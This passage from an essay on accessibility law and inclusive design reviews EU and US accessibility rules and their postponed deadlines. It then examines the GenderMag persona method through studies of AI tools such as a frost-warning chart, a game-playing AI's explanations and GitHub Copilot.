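Many passengers will wait a long time for such a machine, because member states may let operators keep older terminals for the rest of their useful life, up to twenty years after they entered service. A machine installed in May 2025 could therefore stay until May 2045. Service firms with fewer than ten employees and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets are exempt. The Act also makes exceptions where a change would fundamentally alter a product or place a disproportionate burden on a business. These exceptions are similar to the condition that a workable alternative must exist.

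European companies usually show that they comply by following the technical standard EN 301 549. Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026) reports that a new version came out on 2 September 2026 and replaces WCAG 2.1 with 2.2. The new version gains legal effect only when the European Commission cites it in the EU's official journal, which the Authority expected on 16 December. Until then, the 2021 version still applies. The European Disability Forum writes in *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out* that companies have "no more excuses", though five more standards, including one on customer services, are still to come.

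The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires accessibility, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or mark exams. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had left accessibility to voluntary codes, which the European Disability Forum criticised in *Ensure accessibility requirements for all AI* (2022). *Recital 80*, part of the Act's preamble, says universal design should bring "full and equal access for everyone potentially affected". The binding clause, Article 16(l), is narrower and requires providers of high-risk systems to comply with the Accessibility Act and an older directive on public bodies' websites and apps.

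In *EU AI Act*, the law firm Hogan Lovells reads this to mean that the duty applies only where those two directives already cover the system. On that reading, software that interviews applicants for a private employer could be high-risk and still fall outside the AI Act's accessibility duty, because recruitment isn't on the Accessibility Act's list. A court might instead read the clause as extending the same requirements to every high-risk system. General chatbots are not high-risk in themselves, so the clause doesn't cover most of the tools that disabled students use.

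In the United States, a 2024 rule under the Americans with Disabilities Act requires the websites and apps of state and local governments to meet WCAG 2.1 AA. The rule also covers what public bodies provide through contractors, so a city is responsible for the accessibility of a payment page run by a vendor. The Department of Health and Human Services has a similar rule for organisations that receive its funding.

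Legislators and officials have postponed almost all of these duties, generally at the last moment.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| European Accessibility Act | 28 June 2025 | Unchanged, with exceptions for older equipment |
| AI Act, systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
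| US public bodies serving 50,000 people or more | 24 April 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
| Smaller US public bodies and special districts | 26 April 2027 | 26 April 2028 |
| US recipients of federal health funding with 15 or more employees | 11 May 2026 | 11 May 2027 |
| Smaller recipients | 10 May 2027 | 10 May 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the new dates for the AI Act and took effect six days before the first of the old deadlines. It also exempts high-risk systems already on the market unless their makers change the design significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) took effect four days before the deadline it extended.

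The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) also came out four days before the deadline it extended, and the public could comment only afterwards. The Department said it had overestimated public bodies' staff and technology, and worried that residents would sue those that missed the deadline. School associations had written that many districts would need to hire people, and a member of Congress had warned that generative AI could not reliably make scientific teaching materials accessible in bulk. Disability groups answered that the rule had already been through fourteen years of consideration and did not require anything unduly burdensome. The Department replied that the years of discussion did not show whether public bodies could meet the deadline. That is true, but the bodies had had two years since the rule appeared,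 and a blind resident who can't use a city's form must now wait longer for a clear standard to hold the city to. The Act's general ban on discrimination still applies in the meantime.

The Department also objected that the rule links to a web page that links to other pages, whose contents can change without notice. This suggests that the Department may reconsider the standard as well as the dates. Its guide *State and Local Governments* (2026) still tells public bodies to prepare for WCAG 2.1 and advises them to check whether their vendors can supply accessible content.

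Even full compliance would leave many people out. These laws protect disabled people, so they do nothing directly for a passenger who has no bank account, can't read any of the languages offered or doesn't understand the fares. They also don't stop a benefits office from closing all its counters, provided the online form is accessible. The American rule does not cover private shops. The Department of Justice had planned standards for businesses but dropped them in 2017, and when it returned to the subject in 2023, it dealt only with public bodies.

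The rules also set few requirements for how well an AI model works for different people. Under the Accessibility Act, a product that uses speech must offer an alternative to speaking. A ticket machine that misrecognizes half the words of a person with severe dysarthria can therefore comply if it has a keyboard, even if the same condition makes typing slow and painful.

WCAG states that even a page at its highest level will not be accessible to everyone, particularly people with cognitive or learning disabilities. *Guidelines Are Only Half of the Story* (Power, Freire and colleagues, 2012) reports a study in which 32 blind people used 16 websites and encountered 1,383 problems. The WCAG criteria of the time covered only about half of them. The guidelines have improved since, but a team that tested only against them would probably still miss problems that a few blind users could quickly point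 out.

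## Checking a product against other users: the GenderMag method

A team can't check a product against "the user" without a description of that person. GenderMag, short for Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier, gives software teams descriptions of three users and a few questions to ask about them at every step of a task. Burnett, Stumpf and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *GenderMag* to evaluate how well software serves people of different genders.

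The three people are personas called Abi, Pat and Tim. They differ in five problem-solving styles.

| Style | Abi | Pat | Tim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to risk | Avoids it | Avoids it | Tolerates it |
| Confidence with computers, compared with peers | Lower | Medium | Higher |
| Motivation | Wants what the technology can get done | Wants what the technology can get done | Enjoys the technology itself |
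| Taking in information | Gathers it thoroughly before acting | Gathers it thoroughly before acting | Picks out what looks useful |
| Learning | Follows a process | Tries things out and reflects on them | Tries things out, sometimes to excess |

Someone who avoids risk may ignore a feature because it could waste an hour or spoil their work, not only because they fear viruses or stolen data. Abi's problem-solving styles are more common among women and Tim's among men. But Anderson et al. (2021) explain in *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* that the method finds faults by looking at people's styles, not their gender identity.

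*Engineering Gender-Inclusivity into Software* (2019) reports that developers who don't use the method mostly design for Tim's styles and often overlook Abi's. If so, the "universal user" that much software is designed for resembles Tim. Felipe Rodriguez, who programmed De Digitale Stad, also resembled Tim in that he thought discovering things was fun.

According to *How to Debug Inclusivity Bugs?* (2022), a team can give a persona any gender, photograph or education that suits the product, but the five styles stay fixed. The team then picks a task, breaks it into steps and asks three questions at each one:

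1. Will Abi have thought of this subgoal on the way to her main goal?
2. Will she take this action now?
3. If she does the right thing, will she realise it and see that she is getting somewhere?

The evaluators answer yes, no or maybe, and say why. They list each "no" or "maybe" as a fault. If the reason involves one of the five styles, such as Abi's preference for reading everything before she acts, the fault is an inclusivity bug, because it will affect some people more than others.

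### A frost warning, step by step

In *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs*, Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) followed three teams that used the method on their own AI products. One, Team Weather, had built a tool that warns wine growers of damaging cold. Growers across a US state were already using it.

The main screen is a chart of temperatures by date. A blue line shows the forecast low for each day, and a yellow line shows the temperature at which an AI model predicts the grower would lose 10 per cent of the crop. A red diamond appears where the forecast drops below the yellow line. Growers use the chart to decide whether to pay for frost protection, which is expensive and has to start before the cold arrives.

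Suppose Abi runs a small vineyard and is deciding whether to pay to protect her vines this week. She will probably think of comparing the forecast with what her vines can tolerate, since growers already worry about this. But Team Weather noted that she wouldn't know whether the chart described her own farm or farms in general. Someone who avoids risk may not want to spend time on a chart that might be about other people's vines.

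The team recorded another fault when it asked whether Abi would act on a red diamond. The label at the top referred to a 10 per cent loss, but the team was working with the threshold for a 50 per cent loss. Suppose Abi's crop is worth $40,000 and a night's protection costs $6,000. Protection is worth buying to prevent a 50 per cent loss ($20,000) but not a 10 per cent loss ($4,000). A grower who reads everything will notice the mismatch and hesitate, perhaps until it is too late to protect the crop.

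Tim might have the opposite problem. He could see a red diamond, skip the label and pay $6,000 to save $4,000. A short sentence beside the diamond that names the field and gives the likely loss would help both of them, and a link could lead Abi to the details. This follows the method's rule for repairs, which is to support the neglected style without dropping support for the other.

### Do the two ends cover everyone between?

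According to Anderson and colleagues, a product that supports both Abi and Tim also supports every style between theirs. This is usually right for a single style and a single feature. If a warning is complete enough for someone who reads every word and short enough for someone who skims, it will also work for people who read about half of it.

The principle can fail when a product serves the two ends in different ways. A program might offer Abi a twenty-page guide and Tim a screen full of unlabelled buttons. Neither would help Pat much, because Pat likes trying things but avoids risk, and would want to press a button and be able to undo the result.

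People also combine styles. Five styles with two ends each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and Abi and Tim are two of them. If the styles were unrelated and each divided people evenly, one person in 16 would match either Abi or Tim on all five. The same multiplication explains why Daniels found no average man. The styles tend to go together, so the true share is probably higher, but most people will still be a mixture. *Educating Educators to Integrate Inclusive Design Across a 4-Year CS Degree Program* (2022) gives a stricter version of the principle, in which a product must support all three personas at once to support people who mix styles.

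Kerr, Parasrampuria and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Inclusivity in AI Coding Assistants*, watched 20 students use GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, and found that the students generally mixed styles. One student wanted to learn from Copilot's suggestions, as Tim would, but had Abi's lower confidence and felt guilty about asking questions they thought they should be able to answer. A tutorial mode for confident explorers might not help such a person, and neither might a button that just finishes the task.

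Abi and Tim also represent the ends of a range only within a particular group, because the usual questionnaire compares people with their peers. At a software company, Abi is still a software engineer, so a tool that suits both her and Tim may be unusable for a retired grower who has never used a dashboard.

### What three AI teams found

Anderson and colleagues recruited unpaid teams at meetings of research institutes funded by the US National Science Foundation. Team Weather had six members, half of them from the natural sciences. Team Game's five computer scientists were trying to explain the decisions of an AI that plays a larger version of noughts and crosses. Team Farm's engineering technician and data scientist had a prototype that would advise growers when to water their vines.

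All three teams chose the Abi persona. Team Game made her a 27-year-old mechanical engineer, and Team Farm's Abi was a 49-year-old farm manager who used the pronoun "he". In eight search sessions, with repairs in between, the teams found 83 faults in the information the AI gave its users and repaired 47 of them.

| Fault | Found | Repaired | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to interpret | 27 | 14 | Blue and grey rectangles stood for new and old scores, but no legend explained them |
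| No reason to engage | 19 | 10 | Nothing showed that studying the soil graphs would help with watering |
| No clear action | 12 | 8 | Abi would not know to point at a blue rectangle for advice on watering |
| Unclear link between input and output | 9 | 7 | Nothing connected the squares on the game board with the scores beside it |
| Too little information | 9 | 4 | A plot of vines had only the label "OK" |
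| Unclear change | 7 | 4 | Abi might not notice that the graph now showed another plot, and blame herself |
| Total | 83 | 47 | |

The teams mentioned attitude to risk more than any other style, often because they expected Abi to fear wasting her time. They linked unclear changes mostly to her lower confidence. No team had noticed any of the six kinds of fault before the study, but many of the faults were easy to fix with a legend, a label or an explanatory box.

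The repairs could be faulty too. Team Farm put a blue rectangle on a graph, and moving the cursor over it showed users when and how much to irrigate. When the team walked through the new version, it decided that Abi would probably never point at the right spot, so it replaced the rectangle with a picture of a tap and a drop of water.

The share of faults repaired, 57 per cent, doesn't show how much the products improved. Team Farm, for example, left unrepaired a fault it considered critical. It expected Abi to distrust the bare "OK" and check the sensor readings instead of moving on to the next plot, which was dry. One or two researchers also joined each search and helped with the evaluation, so teams working alone might have found fewer than 83 faults in total.

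### When the user doubts the AI

In the first five sessions, the teams used the ordinary method and found 54 of the faults. A member of Team Game pointed out that nobody had considered that Abi might not believe the AI. When ordinary software goes wrong, the problem lies with the user or the interface, but an AI can also be wrong.

Anderson and colleagues first split the third question in two, asking whether Abi would know she had done the right thing if she believed the AI's output, and whether she would know if she didn't believe it. Team Farm found this confusing and went back to the ordinary questions. It found 12 more faults without considering whether Abi might doubt the output.

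The researchers then split the second question instead, asking whether Abi would take the action if she believed what the AI had just told her, and whether she would if she didn't. Team Weather discovered that a grower who doubted the forecast had nothing to do next, because the screen gave her no way to check it. "The assumption is that you believe me," a team member said.

Team Game gave different answers to the two questions about the same button, which let people go back through earlier moves. An Abi who was happy with the AI had no reason to press it. If she doubted the AI, she would want to find out what had gone wrong, and the team found that the explanations were hard to interpret.

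This version had a small measured effect, mostly on the kind of fault teams found. Team Weather found nine faults with it, compared with three in its earlier session. Team Game found eight, compared with five and 25 in its two earlier sessions. The new version averaged 8.5 faults a session and the ordinary one about 11, though the teams had already repaired some of the obvious faults by then. Teams could be expected to think about doubt once a form asked them to, but the dead end they found in the frost tool was real, and the ordinary questions had not brought it up. The designers had also assumed, without listing it as a trait, that the user would trust the AI.

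### Testing the repairs on real users

The teams in the field study only predicted what would trouble people like Abi. Researchers tested the repairs to only one product, Team Game's, in an experiment described in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024). They recruited 69 people who had never taken an AI course, mostly students at one university. They randomly assigned sessions to the two versions, so that 34 people used the original and 35 used the repaired one.

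Participants watched two AI players, Blue and Red, play three games on a board of 36 squares, where a player wins by getting four in a row. Charts beside the board explained Blue's choices. The repaired version also showed the exact chances of winning, losing and drawing for each square, and the five squares Blue had rated highest on its last move.

The participants predicted 17 of Blue's moves and wrote answers about how it played. The researchers scored the answers for understanding, adding points for correct statements, such as that Blue ignored its opponent's moves, and subtracting points for wrong ones. They also measured how much lower Blue rated each predicted square than the one it chose.

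| Measure | Original version | Repaired version | Probability of such a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, everyone | 109 | 129 | 0.049 |
| Understanding, women | 99 | 128 | 0.015 |
| Understanding, people with at least three of Abi's styles | 113 | 141 | 0.030 |
| Prediction error (lower is better) | 0.113 | 0.126 | 0.089 |

Understanding clearly improved among women and among people who resembled Abi. Men's scores also tended to rise, but not significantly. The gap between men's and women's median scores fell from 44 points to 24. Hamid and colleagues report no direct test of whether women gained more than men, so some of this narrowing may be due to chance.

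The results for understanding are weaker than they look. The researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement, because earlier studies of GenderMag had reported only benefits. A two-sided test would double the first three probabilities, and only the women's result would stay below the usual limit of 0.05. The score also counted a statement each time someone made it, so it may have favoured people who wrote a lot.

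The repairs did not make people better at predicting Blue's moves, and may have made them worse. Before one move, 20 of the 34 people with the original version predicted the right square, but only 8 of the 35 with the repaired version did. The new list showed the squares Blue had ranked highest on its previous turn. Red had since moved, and the right square was not on the list. A repair that helps people describe an AI can therefore mislead them about what it will do next. A grower needs to know whether to trust tonight's warning, and neither measure tests that.

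The strongest evidence that the method's predictions can be right comes from Google. In *GenderMag Improves Discoverability in the Field, Especially for Women*, Murphy-Hill, Elizondo and colleagues (2024) studied a tool Google's engineers use to review one another's code. Its Suggest Edit feature let reviewers propose a change directly, but only if they opened a file on its own page and clicked a small pencil icon. In 2019 the researchers and the tool's developers walked through it using the Abi and Tim personas and concluded that people like Abi would be less likely to discover the feature.

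The developers put a labelled button in both places where people read code. They also changed "Save" to "Save suggestion", because a cautious reviewer might think that "Save" would permanently alter the author's code. The researchers then compared the usage records of 21,109 people who had started with the old version and 31,646 who had started with the new one. With the old version, women were 18 per cent less likely than men to discover the feature at any given point. With the new one, both women and men were 2.4 times as likely to discover it as men had been with the old version.

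The study confirmed a predicted barrier, and GenderMag's creators had little part in it. Nearly all the earlier evidence came from Oregon State University, where they developed the method, and so did most of the researchers in both AI studies. Google did not assign the versions at random, so other changes over the years may explain some of the general improvement. Those changes are less likely to explain why the gap disappeared, because they would have had to affect women more than men. An ordinary usability review might also have found a hidden button. Murphy-Hill and colleagues admit that the fix was little more than copying a button and adding some text.

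Google's team repaired only six of the 22 faults it had linked to the personas' styles. It left one unrepaired because the change would have suited some users but confused others who thought about the tool differently. Sometimes a design cannot serve both groups, or at least doing so is not worth the effort.

Kerr and colleagues' study of Copilot suggests that a team can miss problems by using only Abi. Of the five problems they identified, three mainly affected students like Abi. For example, students could accept a suggestion with a single key and undo it later, which suited those who liked to experiment but not those who wanted to be sure first. The fourth affected students with Tim's motivation, who wanted to learn from the suggestions but got little help with that. The fifth was that Copilot tended to offer complete solutions, which led students like Abi to give up their own ideas and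 annoyed students like Tim.

The three AI teams left Tim out to save time. Kerr and colleagues left out students who scored in the middle on a style because there were too few of them, so their study can't show whether a product that served both ends would also have served the middle.

### What the five styles leave out

Anderson and colleagues begin their paper with a farmer who might know little mathematics or be unable to afford frost protection. Neither problem falls under the five styles. A team can make Abi poor when it writes her background, but a fault counts as an inclusivity bug only if the team can tie it to a style. If the frost tool recommends protection she can't afford, the evaluators may not record a fault, because she understands the advice.

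Abi can presumably also see the coloured lines, read English and get online. Like the universal user, she has whatever traits the team assumes, except where the styles specify them. A team could check the whole chart using Abi, answer "yes" to every question, and still release a tool that is useless to a blind grower.

*From GenderMag to InclusiveMag* (2019) describes InclusiveMag, the more general method that its creators used to generate GenderMag. Teams could use it to produce personas for other differences between people, such as eyesight, but someone would have to research each set, and every extra persona takes time. At Google, evaluating one feature with two personas took about three and a half hours of workshops, and the redesign took two more days. Asking a few blind growers to try the chart would often be quicker.

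### Personas as stereotypes

A detailed description of a user can still be inaccurate. Turner and Turner review research in which designers wrote personas that reflected their own favourite ideas, and in which office politics shaped personas more than users' needs did. Attempts to include more ethnic groups sometimes produced personas with different skin colours but the same bland character. Even good personas can have little effect, as in one project where the clients' competing technical priorities outweighed them.

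GenderMag avoids some of this because its styles come from research and a team cannot alter them to suit its plans. It presents Pat as both Patricia and Patrick, with identical styles, to show that the styles matter rather than gender. But evaluators who work with Abi, an unconfident, cautious woman, may generalize from her to women as a whole, which would strengthen the idea of fixed gender traits that critics of the Dutch studies disputed.

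Among Hamid and colleagues' participants, 24 of the 36 women (67 per cent) and 12 of the 28 men (43 per cent) had mostly Abi's styles. A designer who assumed that all of the women and none of the men were like Abi would have been wrong about 12 women and 12 men.

Teams can make Abi a man, as Team Farm did, but the choice may affect the results. *GenderMag 2.0*, a student thesis, piloted the method with a transgender, a non-binary and a cisgender persona. The persona's gender seemed to influence both how many faults the evaluators found and how much they stereotyped. But Murphy-Hill and colleagues kept the standard photographs because earlier research had found that a persona's appearance made little difference. A cautious team could give half its evaluators Abigail and half Abishek, then combine their lists of faults.
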